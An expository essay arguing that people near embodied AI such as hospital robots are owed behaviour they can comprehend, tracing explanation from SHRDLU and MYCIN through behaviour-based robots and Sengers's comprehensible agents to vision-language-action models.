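# Comprehensible behaviour as an ethical requirement for embodied AI

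## What it means to understand what a robot is doing

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, such as a robot or a driverless vehicle. These machines share corridors, pavements and shop floors with people who did not build them and often did not ask for them. It is an open question in the ethics of robotics whether those people have a moral claim to behaviour they can make sense of, how strong the claim is, and who has to meet it. Comprehensibility of behaviour is the degree to which a given person can correctly tell what a machine is doing, what it will do next, why, and where its abilities end.

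### A robot at a bedside

In a hypothetical case, a wheeled robot with one arm enters a hospital ward, drives to the bed of a patient recovering from surgery, stops for some seconds, then turns and leaves. This could have several explanations. The robot may have been bringing medicine and been unable to match the patient's wristband to the order. A visitor's chair may have blocked its arm, a nurse may have cancelled the errand remotely, or its battery may have run low. Or it may only have been using the gap between the beds to turn round.

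The patient could want to know four things. The answer to "What is it doing?" is a description, such as delivering, measuring or parking. The answer to "What will it do next?" is a prediction, which is the most urgent of the four for someone lying within reach of an arm. The answer to "Why did it leave?" is a reason or a cause. The fourth question is what the robot's limits are and who controls it, which belong together in practice. A patient who knows that the robot cannot detect a hand on the bed rail will move the hand. A patient who knows that a nurse is steering it through a camera may want to draw the curtain, and also knows whom to complain to.

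A person can have one of these answers without the others. A visitor who comes every evening may predict that the robot will be back at eight without knowing what it is for. A safety officer may establish exactly why it left on Tuesday but still be unable to predict what it will do on Wednesday.

The people who ask what a robot is doing are in very different positions. An operator sends, steers or supervises the robot, and has training, a screen and a way to stop it. A bystander is a person near the robot who neither operates it nor chose to deal with it. If a hospital robot approaches a patient who was never offered a choice, that patient is a bystander, and so is the patient in the next bed. Bystanders have a few seconds and no training, and can observe only the outside of the machine. An investigator reconstructs events afterwards for a hospital, an insurer or a court, and has weeks to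 work and access to the logs.

An answer that serves one of them may be useless to another. Hours of sensor recordings are very useful to an investigator but not to the patient, while a light that blinks before the robot turns helps the patient but not the investigator. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, the roboticists Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) recommend simplified explanations for everyday users and detailed ones for developers, and they warn that a robot that discloses too much can overwhelm people. Whether a robot's behaviour is comprehensible therefore always depends on who is trying to understand it. The word "correctly" in the definition of comprehensibility also matters, since a patient who wrongly feels sure that the robot was checking on them has not understood it.

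Transparency is the availability of true information about how a system works or what state it is in, whether or not anyone understands it. If the hospital put the robot's full technical file on its website, the robot would be more transparent, but the patient would not understand it any better. An explanation answers a person's question about why a system acted as it did, and it is faithful if the stated reason reflects the process that actually produced the action. If the robot announced that it was leaving to let the patient sleep when its battery had in fact run low, the explanation would be reassuring but unfaithful, and it would give the patient a false belief about what the robot responds to.

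Robotics researchers use "transparency" more loosely than this. Mazzola and colleagues, for instance, use it to mean that people can understand a robot, and they treat clear movement and spoken reasons as parts of it. The narrower sense is worth keeping because a hospital can disclose everything it is asked to without helping the patient understand what the robot is doing.

### Behaviour and internals

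People ride lifts without knowing anything about the circuits. They know that the button brings the car, that the doors reopen if they touch someone's arm, that a plate on the wall gives the maximum load, and that the alarm alerts someone. So they know what the lift is doing, what it will do next, roughly why, and what its limits are.

Interpretability is the degree to which someone who inspects a system's internal workings can understand them, and a machine can have comprehensible behaviour with very little of it. What an inspector would find depends on how engineers built the controller. Symbolic AI manipulates explicit, readable statements such as rules, goals and plans, so the program may contain a line that sent the robot away from the bed. A behaviour-based robot has no such line, because it has many simple links between sensing and acting instead of a central plan. A vision-language-action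 model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, and what it has learned is stored in a very large set of numerical weights. Someone in the bed would see the robot stop, turn and leave in all three cases.

An engineer can also have access to a robot's every weight and line of code and still be unable to say where it will go next. Requiring that people be able to follow a machine's behaviour is therefore different from requiring readable internals, and meeting one requirement does not guarantee meeting the other. The two are most closely connected when people ask why a robot did something, because only evidence about its internals can show whether a stated reason is the real one.

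### Three stances

A bystander has to predict a robot's behaviour from what can be seen from the outside. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) described three strategies for making such predictions, which he called stances, and illustrated them with a person trying to predict the moves of a chess computer.

An observer taking the physical stance predicts what an object will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. Nobody could predict a chess computer this way in practice, because there are too many relevant variables. But only this stance lets people predict malfunctions, and they mostly use it for breakdowns with an obvious cause, such as a machine that will not respond because it is not plugged in. A patient who sees a bed sheet wound round the robot's wheel and expects the wheel to stick is using the physical stance.

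An observer who takes the design stance predicts what an object will do from what its parts are for, ignoring what they are made of, and assumes that each part will do its job. In Dennett's example, a typewriter's bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin, provided the machine is in working order. The observer's knowledge of the design can be very coarse. A nurse who remembers from training that the robot returns to its dock after a failed wristband scan can predict that it will leave the bedside, even with no idea how the scanner works.

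The intentional stance goes further and assumes that the design is good. The observer assigns the machine goals, constraints and information about its situation, works out the most rational action given all three, and expects the machine to take it. Dennett judged that by 1971 the best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that a player could predict their moves, and so hope to beat them, only by treating them as intelligent opponents.

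A person can take the intentional stance towards a machine without believing that it has a mind. Dennett claimed that ascribing beliefs and desires yields predictions, and that the calculation is the same whether one speaks of beliefs or of an information store. Datteri (2025) makes the same point about robots in *Folk-Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness*. Two people who ascribe the same mental states to a robot, but disagree about whether those states really exist, would make the same predictions, other things equal. In *Social robots and the intentional stance*, Veit and Browning (2023) use the distinction between the design and intentional stances to explain why people treat a social robot as a mere artefact and, in the same encounter, deal with it as if it were an agent. Some people go further and credit robots with feelings or concern that the robots lack,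 which is a separate problem.

Dennett acknowledged that intentional predictions are precarious. They fail if the observer cannot tell what goals and information the machine has, if these do not single out one best action, if the observer is worse than the machine at finding that action, or if the machine's design has a flaw. The patient in the ward faces nearly all of these problems, whereas a chess player at least knows that the computer is playing to win and can look up the rules.

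He also tied each stance to a role. The opponent takes the intentional stance, the redesigner the design stance, and the repairman the physical stance. The hospital's audiences match these roles only roughly. Trained operators can rely on the design stance, and an investigator may need all three. Bystanders mostly have the intentional stance, or what little they have learned from similar machines.

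### Reading a goal from a movement

Dennett's account starts from an observer who already has some idea of the goal, and psychologists have studied how people form that idea. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, distinguish two kinds of inference. In action-to-goal inference, the observer sees part of an action and works out what it is for. Someone who sees a person fill a kettle and reach for a jar of coffee beans infers that the person is making coffee. In goal-to-action inference, the observer knows the goal and anticipates the steps. Someone who knows that a person is making coffee expects them to get water and heat it. In ordinary life people do both at once and revise as they go, so if the person then reaches for the tea bags, the observer infers that they are making tea.

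Neither inference has a unique solution. Countless actions lead to a cup of coffee, and countless goals fit the act of pouring water into a cup, among them filling the cup, emptying the bottle and measuring the water. An observer can only choose among them by assuming something extra, and Csibra and Gergely compare three candidate assumptions:

- **Association:** this action will lead to whatever similar actions led to before.
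- **Simulation:** the actor is built like me, so I can ask what I would be after if I moved like that.
- **Efficiency:** the actor is taking the least costly route to its goal that the situation allows.

Association does not help an observer understand a robot or a manoeuvre they have never seen. Simulation fails when the actor's body is plainly unlike the observer's, as when a patient watches a wheeled robot with one arm. This leaves efficiency as the way to understand such a robot on a first encounter.

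In *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely illustrate the efficiency assumption with an agent that jumps into the air on its way to another object. Observers interpret the jump as a means of reaching the object only if there is a barrier in the path, because otherwise nothing justifies jumping. Infants of about six months already interpret actions this way, including those of robots, boxes, balls and two-dimensional shapes on a screen. By the age of one, infants who see an agent jump on its way to a goal while part of its path is hidden also infer that the hidden part contains a barrier. Observers can make all these inferences without thinking about minds, using only the state of the world, the possible end state and the effort needed to get there.

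In the patient's case, the robot drives straight towards the bed and slows, so the bed is its likely goal, since this path would be a wasteful way of going anywhere else. It stops within arm's length, which suggests that it is about to use its arm. Then it leaves without doing anything, and the patient can see no outcome that would justify the trip. The patient can suppose a hidden obstacle, as the infants do, or a change of goal, or a breakdown, but cannot tell which from the movement alone.

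Two properties of movement correspond to the two inferences. Legibility is the property of a movement that lets an observer infer its goal quickly and correctly. Predictability is the property of a movement that matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. The definitions come from the roboticists Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, who built them on Csibra and Gergely's distinction and showed that the two can conflict. When a robot hand reaches for one of two objects that stand close together, the direct path is the predictable one, but for much of its length it leaves the target in doubt. A path that bends away from the wrong object settles the matter sooner, and it is not the path that someone who knew the target would have expected. A hospital robot heading for one of two adjacent beds presents the same choice.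 (The mathematics of these inferences belongs with the design of movement.)

Proponents of the efficiency assumption acknowledge that observers will draw wrong conclusions from it if they do not know the constraints on the actor or the situation. Infants who have not yet learned what human bodies can do sometimes expect a person to perform an impossible movement because it would be the shortest. Adults are in much the same position with an unfamiliar robot. They cannot see whether it can easily turn on the spot, or whether it is taking the long way round the ward to avoid a glass door that its sensors detect poorly.

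### What the machine can perceive

What the robot's sensors register may be the most troublesome of the hidden constraints. Csibra and Gergely suspect that even adults explain most actions without appealing to mental states, and invoke them when the actor's picture of the world doesn't match reality. This mismatch is common in robots and hard to spot from outside. It also directly affects safety, because whether a person steps in front of a moving robot depends on whether they think it has detected them.

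Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See What I See?*, tested how well people judge what a robot has seen, in four experiments with 155 participants. Participants watched videos in which a humanoid robot called Pepper pointed to one of two baskets when someone asked it where a ball was. In the critical trial, an experimenter drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other basket. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms each participant glanced at before the robot pointed, and this glance served as a prediction of where it would point. A glance towards the old location meant that the participant thought the robot had not seen the switch.

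When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people whose glances the tracker captured expected the robot to be fooled, as a human would be. When the curtain was transparent, the glances split four to six, which is no better than guessing. People assumed the robot had human limits but were much less sure that it had human abilities. Another experiment, on whether participants thought the robot could hear the ball being moved, is harder to use. All eight recorded glances went to one arm, and Thellman and Ziemke conclude that participants credited the robot with hearing. But under their scoring rule, a robot that had heard nothing would raise that same arm.

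The experiment on learning is the most informative for ethics. Participants saw robots that violated the human pattern, either pointing correctly despite the opaque curtain or failing despite the transparent one. Their predictions were correct 26% of the time in the first trial, 64% after a single demonstration, and between 69% and 75% over the next three trials. So people adjust quickly, but about three in ten predictions remain wrong. A nurse who works beside the robot for a month benefits from this learning, while a visitor who meets it once in a corridor is in the same position as participants in the first trial.

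When people were shown an on-screen statement in advance of what the robot could and could not perceive, 63% of predictions were correct, compared with 44% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. This does not establish that notices are useless, because the comparison rests on 74 glances and the statement did help significantly for the opaque curtain taken alone. The study also used only one model of robot, shown on video, and participants whose average age was about 25. Its firmest result is that people meeting a robot for the first time use human perception as their guide to what it can perceive.

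This affects spoken reasons as well as movement. In a later article, *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, Thellman and Ziemke argue that explaining a robot's behaviour to people depends on whether they can tell what the robot has registered about its surroundings. "I left because the chair was in the way" will puzzle a patient who assumes the robot could see the free space on the other side of the bed.

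### What kind of requirement

An ethical requirement is something someone must do, whether or not the law requires it. Calling comprehensible behaviour an ethical requirement leaves at least three questions unsettled.

The requirement that a robot be comprehensible could be absolute or pro tanto. An absolute requirement would forbid the hospital from using any robot that patients cannot follow, whatever good the robot did. A pro tanto requirement always counts morally, but other requirements can outweigh it. Suppose the robot left because the patient's HIV medication needed a second signature. Saying so aloud would answer the patient's question but also inform the rest of the ward. Privacy should take priority here, which the absolute reading has trouble allowing. On the pro tanto reading, the hospital can withhold the explanation at the time but still has a reason to give it later, in private.

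Another question is why comprehensibility matters. It may matter for its effects, such as fewer collisions or an easier search for the cause of an accident, in itself, as part of treating people properly, or for both reasons. A robot might never harm anyone, yet leave a patient with no way of ever finding out what it was doing at the bed. If only effects count, nothing has gone wrong. Anyone who thinks something has gone wrong holds that understanding has value of its own. The two claims need different evidence, because accident statistics could in principle refute the claim about effects but not the claim that understanding is valuable in itself.

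The duty to make a robot's behaviour comprehensible falls on people and organisations, not on the robot. Designers decide how the robot moves, what it signals and what it records. Deployers, here the hospital, decide where and when it goes, what the staff learn about it, and whether its side carries a name and telephone number. Neither can fulfil the duty alone, because the manufacturer does not know the ward and the hospital cannot rebuild the controller.

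No one can guarantee that every person understands what a robot is doing. Some patients are asleep, sedated or blind, and some visitors are young children. A workable requirement would more plausibly be that designers and deployers make the robot behave in ways that a person in the bystander's position could interpret correctly, given the time and senses such a person has, and provide someone to ask when they cannot.

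### Where people meet robots now

Most robots are still in factories. About 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, and the large majority of them follow scripted or remotely controlled routines. Fewer robots work among the public, but their number is growing faster. Almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to federation figures in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). About 117,500 of these were for transport and logistics. The next largest group was hospitality robots, mostly used for guiding people, giving information and telepresence, followed by cleaning robots. Sales of medical robots rose by 19%.

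Full-size humanoids are still rare, with about 7,000 sold in 2025, and many of their current uses need a human to control them remotely. A bystander therefore has reason to ask who is controlling a robot, since the same robot may run on its own software in the morning and be operated remotely in the afternoon.

Autonomous robots are better at moving around than at handling objects. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed them task by task, found that robots already navigate in commercial use, delivering food in several cities, carrying goods through warehouses and inspecting remote infrastructure. Few robots handle objects commercially, except for simple tasks in controlled settings. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows a wide range of warehouse items at close to human speed, but it works in a zone that people do not enter. The robots that people meet today therefore mostly move around them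 and seldom reach for anything. The bedside robot's wheels are ordinary technology, but its arm is near the limit of what current robots can do. The most capable systems for controlling such arms now run on large pretrained neural networks, including vision-language-action models.

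## From symbolic programs to embodied agents

Symbolic programs, behaviour-based robots and vision-language-action models each leave something different unexplained when a person asks why a machine acted. The easiest to explain is a symbolic program from around 1970 that had no body.

### A program that could say why

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT, conversed in typed English about toy blocks on a table. It moved the blocks with a robot hand that existed only on a screen, and it answered questions about what it had done. In one session the user asked it to build a stack, and later asked why it had picked up a green pyramid along the way. SHRDLU replied that it wanted to get rid of the pyramid. When the user kept asking why, SHRDLU said it had got rid of the pyramid to clean off a red cube, cleaned off the cube to put it on a large green one, and done that to build the stack, which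 it had built "because you asked me to".

SHRDLU drew these answers from a tree of goals that it kept in memory. To carry out a command, it set a goal, split it into subgoals, and kept splitting until it reached movements it could make directly. To answer "why", it found the event, looked up the goal that had called for it, and stated that goal in English. Each further "why" took it one step up the tree, until it reached the user's command. To answer "how", it went down the tree, and at the bottom it could only reply that it was unable to analyse how. When the user asked why it had dropped a block that it had never dropped, it replied that it could not explain a non-existent event.

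These explanations were faithful because the tree that produced the movements also supplied the answers. But unlike any robot, SHRDLU had complete information about the position, size and colour of every block without having to look, and nothing ever slipped from its grip. Winograd designed the block world more to give the program something to talk about than to be realistic. If a hospital robot kept a similar tree, it could report that it had gone to the bed to deliver medicine. But the tree could not explain why the robot had stopped if the cause was mistaking a fold in the curtain for a person.

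### Which rule fired, and why the rule is sound

MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s, advised physicians on treating bacterial infections. Its medical knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules. A rule might conclude that a certain organism was probably the cause, based on the patient's condition and how the bacterium looked under the microscope. To find out whether that organism was present, MYCIN worked backwards, looking for rules with that conclusion, checking their conditions, and asking the physician for any missing facts.

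A physician puzzled by a question from MYCIN could type WHY, and the program would display the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that needed that rule's conclusion, much as in SHRDLU. HOW displayed the steps the program would take to reach a given goal. The developers had a practical motive for including these commands. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts and non-experts alike are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain its actions.

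Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, identified a gap in explanations of this kind, which translate a program's code, or a trace of its execution, into English. They can adequately describe what the program did, but they cannot show why this was reasonable unless a programmer has written the justification in advance as fixed text. The programmer needs the justification only while writing the program, and the program runs without it, so it never gets into the code.

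MYCIN had a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. A trace would show the child's age and the rule, but not the reason for the rule, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. MYCIN applied the rule correctly without containing any information about teeth. According to *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, such reasons are missing throughout the rule base. Rules that link symptoms to diagnoses are compressed versions of models of disease, and only the underlying models can justify them.

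Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, a system that recorded the decisions behind a consulting program while the program was being written. The test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which Swartout had worked on and which already adjusted doses of a heart drug very well. With XPLAIN's record, the advisor could explain that it lowered the dose for a patient with high blood calcium because calcium and digitalis both make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely. Designers can therefore build justifications into a program, but only if they preserve their own reasoning as part of it.

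The hospital robot would have the same gap. Suppose a rule sends it back to its dock after two failed wristband scans. An investigator with a perfect trace could establish that this rule fired. But the patient may want to know why two failures are enough to cancel a delivery, when a nurse would have read the name on the wristband. Someone at the manufacturer may have a good answer, such as the danger of giving a drug to the wrong person, but that reason is not recorded in the robot.

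### Robots with no plan to report

Symbolic control was hard to put into a body. Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s and early 1970s, worked in cycles of sensing its surroundings, building an internal model of them, deciding what to do and doing it. Each cycle could take more than an hour, even in a carefully prepared environment (Sengers 1998, *Anti-Boxology*). A robot like this leaves an excellent record of its reasoning, but it is too slow to share a corridor with people.

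In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, proposed building robots from behaviours, such as avoiding objects, wandering and following walls, each of which connects sensing directly to action. Shakey, by contrast, had separate parts for perceiving, modelling, planning and acting, and information had to pass through all of them before the robot moved. In Brooks's approach, a designer starts with the simplest behaviour, gets it working on the real robot, and adds the next one on top. All the layers run at the same time, and a higher layer takes over by blocking the output of a lower one or feeding it false input. Otherwise the behaviours affect each other mostly through the changes they make in the world. Brooks's insect-like robots, built this way, could walk quickly around an office.

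Suppose the hospital robot worked this way, with one layer that avoids obstacles and another that approaches beds where a call light is on. A visitor shifts a chair, the avoidance layer turns the robot, the call light drops out of its camera's view, and the robot wanders off. The robot never decided to leave, and it contains no plan that someone could print out. An engineer could still log which layer controlled the wheels at each moment and correctly identify the cause from the log. But the log would not show what purpose leaving the bed served, because it served none. Brooks thought that animals were much the same, and in a passage that Sengers quotes, he described them as a mess of mechanisms that produces "the behavior that we observe and rationalize".

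The behaviour of such robots can still have reasons, held by their designers. *Schizophrenia and Narrative in Artificial Agents* (Sengers, 2004) describes a robot that processes a camera image into one of two control signals, one for a gait that suits carpet and the other for a gait that suits bare floor. The code may contain no variable called "on carpet", but its designer had to think in terms of carpets to write it. Swartout also found that designers held the justifications missing from symbolic programs. In both cases, an investigator would learn more by questioning the designers than by examining the machine.

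A machine is much harder to understand when one can only watch it. In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary carts with a few sensors and motors. One cart has a light sensor and a motor on each side, and more light makes the connected motor run faster. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the motor nearer a lamp runs faster and the cart turns away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the cart turns towards the lamp and speeds up until it hits the lamp. Onlookers would call the first cart timid and the second aggressive, although the two differ only in which sensor connects to which motor.

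Braitenberg concluded that it is far easier to invent a machine that behaves interestingly than to work out from its behaviour how it operates. Many mechanisms can produce the same movements, and observers tend to credit a machine with more complexity than it has. Bystanders may still be able to predict a robot without knowing its mechanism. A person who thinks the second cart is aggressive will rightly get out of its way. But if the lamp moves, someone who believes the cart is angry with them will wrongly expect it to keep following them.

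### Plans and mutual intelligibility

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, questioned whether plans explain human action either. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) she argued that people use plans as a resource when they prepare for an action or look back on it, but that plans do not determine the action itself. Someone about to canoe through rapids may study the river and plan to keep left and then cut between two rocks. Once in the water, they respond to the current with whatever skill they have, and the plan at most puts them in a good position to do so.

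If she was right, even SHRDLU's tree of goals is a poor model for explaining what a machine does in the physical world. A robot with a complete plan for crossing a ward will spend most of the crossing reacting to feet, trolleys and doors that the plan doesn't include. Reading back the plan would explain where the robot was going, but probably not why it suddenly swerved.

Suchman also studied misunderstandings between people and machines by filming pairs of first-time users at a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system contained a plan for each copying job and interpreted everything the users did as a step in that plan. But it registered only a few things, such as button presses and whether a cover was open. It had no access to the users' conversation about what they were trying to do and what confused them. If they made a mistake that the sensors could not distinguish from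 a correct step, the machine displayed the next instruction, and the users took this to mean they had done the step correctly.

People in conversation often misunderstand each other, but they notice and repair the misunderstandings using everything they can see and hear. Suchman called the result mutual intelligibility, and argued that the copier could not take part in it because it had access to so little of the situation. Information that flows from person to robot, such as a patient's frown, therefore matters ethically too, although discussions of comprehensible behaviour usually focus on what flows from robot to person. A hospital robot that registers a hand raised in alarm can stop, whereas one that detects only obstacles will carry on, however clearly it signals.

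### Why an agent with many behaviours looks incoherent

Sengers took up the observer's problem in work on agents, meaning programs or robots that act without a human directing each step. Designers of behaviour-based agents could make individual behaviours clear and expressive, but the overall impression lost coherence as they combined more of them. Brooks himself had named integrating more than a dozen behaviours as a challenge for the field.

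Sengers traced the incoherence to the way such agents continually redecide which behaviour best suits the moment and switch to it. The designer builds each behaviour separately, so the one that takes over has no information about what came before it or why the change happened. Viewers can usually tell what the agent is doing but not why it stopped doing something else. They still try to connect the behaviours, because they see them one after another. Sengers drew on the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who held that people understand objects through cause and effect but understand purposeful action by arranging it into a story. An agent that switches abruptly between behaviours is hard to fit into a story, even when every switch is correct.

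She called this condition schizophrenia, a deliberately loaded word. Critics of psychiatric institutions in the 1960s had accused doctors of making patients incomprehensible by reducing them to lists of unrelated symptoms, and she argued that engineers did something similar to agents by dividing them into unrelated behaviours. The technical argument does not depend on the comparison.

The usual remedy had been to add an explanation system afterwards, but *Designing Comprehensible Agents* (Sengers, 1999) described the results as often disappointing. Sengers proposed making comprehensibility a central aim from the start, and built an architecture with four innovations, called the Expressivator, to do it. She tested it in an animated world called the Industrial Graveyard, where a bullying Overseer controls a discarded desk lamp called the Patient.

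The first was to organise the agent around what viewers should notice. Instead of ordinary behaviours, the designer builds signs, which are small sets of movements that a viewer is likely to read in a certain way. The designer then combines these into signifiers, which are activities such as sighing or moping by the fence. Sengers's redesign of a game of follow-the-leader shows the difference. In her earlier version, one behaviour copied the leader's jumps, another copied its squashing movements, and a third checked whether the agent had fallen behind. This worked well, but the agent gathered information about the leader in all three behaviours, usually without moving its eyes, so viewers could not see it watching. The new design had separate activities for watching the leader, copying it and catching up, because viewers needed to recognise each of these.

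The agent also keeps track of what it has already conveyed, a technique Sengers called sign management. Viewers take time to understand the agent's actions. If the lamp starts banging its head on the ground, they have to see several blows before they realise what it is doing. The program therefore records an activity as communicated only once the viewer has had time to notice it, and other behaviours can check this record before they start.

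Transitions were the core of the design. A transition is a short behaviour between two activities that shows why the agent is changing from one to the other. Its first part, a trigger, runs in the background and detects the conditions for a change, such as the Overseer's approach during exploration. The trigger then stores which activity should stop, which should replace it, and a label for the reason, such as fear of the Overseer. The second part uses the label to choose movements that express that reason.

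Transitions need capabilities that ordinary behaviours lack, so Sengers added what she called metalevel controls. These let a behaviour detect which others are running, delete them, start new ones, and change how they proceed. One activity can then influence the next. For instance, the Patient can throw annoyed glances at the Overseer while doing a task it was forced into.

One scene shows how these parts work together. The Patient, a lamp, is reading a timetable on a fence when the Overseer comes up behind the lamp and sets the time to ten o'clock, the hour for exercise. Without transitions, the Patient starts exercising as soon as it detects the Overseer, which is correct but baffling to watch. With transitions, it glances at the Overseer and goes back to reading, as if nothing had registered. Then it jumps, looks round again, checks the time and the timetable, whirls to face the Overseer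 and exercises frantically, slowing down as the Overseer leaves. The viewer can now piece together a story in which the Patient noticed its guard late, worked out what the guard wanted, and obeyed out of fear.

According to Sengers, the trigger selects the new activity and the reason for it before the expressive movements begin. By the time the Patient consults the timetable, the decision to exercise has already been made, so the Patient shows its real reason but only acts out the deliberation. In another case, Sengers changed the mechanism to fit the display. At first, the Patient's fear level rose whenever the Overseer was near, even if the Patient didn't show it, so its later fearful behaviour seemed to have no cause. She rewrote the program so that fear rose only when the Patient visibly reacted. She admitted that this was dubious psychology, but it kept viewers informed. Changing the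 mechanism in this way also makes the display accurate, an approach that SHRDLU's designers never needed to consider.

### What evaluation there was

There is little evidence that this helped viewers. Sengers planned a user study that never took place. People who watched a scene in which the Patient dies seemed to understand it better and to pity the lamp more when it included transitions, but these were impressions from demonstrations, and Sengers said the system had not been tested rigorously enough to settle the matter. The animation was also weak. She roughed out convincing head-banging in about five minutes with an animation editor, but needed days to reproduce it in the agent's own programming language, where it often looked like nodding or a seizure.

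She did propose a test in which viewers would use a version with transitions or one without, and say aloud what they thought the agent was doing and why. Researchers would then compare these comments with what the designer had meant to convey. This would measure comprehensibility more directly than asking whether people liked the agent. But she also suggested that statistics might be the wrong way to judge an agent, because a designer could reasonably prefer one that affects a few people deeply to one that affects many slightly. That standard is fair for a novel or an animated lamp, but it doesn't suit a hospital robot, which nearly everyone who meets it has to be able to understand.

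The evidence on how much work and time transitions require is better. Twenty-four signifiers could in principle require almost 600 transitions, one for each ordered pair. Grouping them into two levels reduced the maximum to just under 150. Sengers wrote only 40, because many of the possible changes made no sense and some transitions could serve several purposes. The work is therefore manageable for a robot with a few dozen activities. Deleting an old behaviour also delayed the Patient's reactions by roughly a tenth of a second, and the expressive movements took longer still. These delays are acceptable for a lamp on a screen but not for a robot that has to brake for a child, so in a real ward some changes of behaviour would have to come first and be explained later.

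### From image to movement in a learned controller

In the systems described so far, a designer wrote each goal, rule or behaviour, whereas a vision-language-action model learns its behaviour from examples. Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026) trace this change in *Foundation Models in Robotics*. From about 2018, engineers used large pretrained networks to recognise objects and interpret spoken requests, while hand-written software still planned the movements. Later, they trained a single network to do these tasks and produce the robot's actions as well.

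Suppose a robot arm beside the hospital bed receives the instruction "pick up the cup". OpenVLA, an openly available model from 2024, would handle it roughly as follows:

1. The camera takes a picture, and the software scales it to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 256 small squares.
2. A vision network turns each square into a long list of numbers that captures what is in it, such as an edge, a handle or part of a hand.
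3. The software splits the instruction into short pieces of text and turns these into lists of numbers too.
4. A large language model with about seven billion weights combines all the lists, layer by layer, so that the word "cup" can affect how much each part of the image counts.
5. The network outputs seven values: how far the gripper should move in each of three directions, how far it should turn about each of three axes, and whether it should open or close.
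6. Conventional control software converts these values into motor commands, the arm moves slightly, the camera takes another picture, and the process starts again.

OpenVLA outputs each of the seven values as one of 256 steps, the same way a chatbot generates its next word. If the gripper can move up to 5 centimetres either way, each step is about 0.4 millimetres. Other models output continuous values instead. π0, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024, starts from random numbers and refines them over about ten rounds into a smooth sequence of 50 movements, which fixes a short stretch of motion in advance.

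The weights come from training on recordings of robots at work, in many of which a person operates the arm remotely. At each moment in a recording, the model assigns a probability p to the movement the robot made. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which for a model like OpenVLA is −log p. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, and 0.5 gives about 0.7. Over many recordings, the model comes to favour the movements a human operator would have made in a similar scene.

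Suppose the arm stops halfway to the cup. Engineers can have a complete record of the images, the instruction, the weights and every number the network computed. They can rerun the moment and experiment on it, for example by editing the patient's hand out of the image to see whether the arm would have carried on. This can identify the cause quite reliably, but nothing in the record is labelled as a goal or a reason. Psiris and colleagues list limited interpretability and diagnosability among the main open problems with these models.

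The designers can't fill this gap as Swartout's programmers or the designer of the carpet-sensing robot could, because no one ever thought "stop if there is a hand near the cup". They can, however, explain the training. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, point out that even a learned system needs an explicit goal function, the mathematical criterion that scores its performance. In this example the criterion rewards imitating human operators. That explains why the arm behaves sensibly in general, but not why it stopped here. The operators may have stopped to avoid hands, while the network learned to stop at the sight of a white sleeve, because hands and white sleeves appeared together in the recordings. The arm would then behave correctly in most cases but fail to stop for a patient whose arms are bare.

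### Does having a body change the question?

Many people who write about robots think comprehensibility is a different problem for machines with bodies, and they can draw three arguments for this from the history. A robot may contain no readable reason for its behaviour that it could report. Its behaviour depends on its surroundings as much as on its program. People also watch it continuously, whereas the users of MYCIN typed a question and read the answer.

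The argument about missing reasons is the weakest, because it concerns a system's architecture rather than its body. Shakey was a physical robot that kept explicit plans, while a chatbot has no body and its weights are as hard to read as those of a vision-language-action model. Embodiment matters only indirectly, because the demands of moving among people pushed engineers away from slow, readable controllers. Faster computers have since weakened that pressure, and a modern robot can replan many times a second.

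Surroundings matter more in explaining an embodied agent than in explaining a symbolic program. SHRDLU could explain itself from its own memory because that memory contained its whole world. Someone with the wiring diagram of one of Braitenberg's carts could not explain its behaviour without knowing where the lamps were. An investigator of a robot accident therefore needs a record of what the sensors registered, as well as any record of goals or rules. Bystanders face the same difficulty, since Thellman and Ziemke's experiments showed that people are poor at judging what a robot has detected.

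The argument from continuous watching is the most convincing. A physician could ignore MYCIN until a question appeared on the screen, but a patient starts to interpret a robot as soon as it comes through the door. Csibra and Gergely's work suggests that people interpret moving things this way from infancy. Unlike MYCIN, a robot therefore cannot stay neutral by being silent. If it pauses at the bed without a signal, the patient will draw some conclusion from the pause and may act on it within seconds. Sengers's animated lamp raised the same difficulty without a physical body, so the difficulty comes from visible action over time, though a physical body makes mistakes more serious.

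Symbolic programs did not satisfy their users either, so the contrast should not be drawn too sharply. Swartout showed that their traces lacked justifications, and raw traces are also too detailed for most people. When programmers extended the symbolic agent language Gwendolen to answer why-questions, they had to leave out some recorded events so that ordinary users could understand the answers. Readable internals helped, but people still had to choose what to show and add what was missing.

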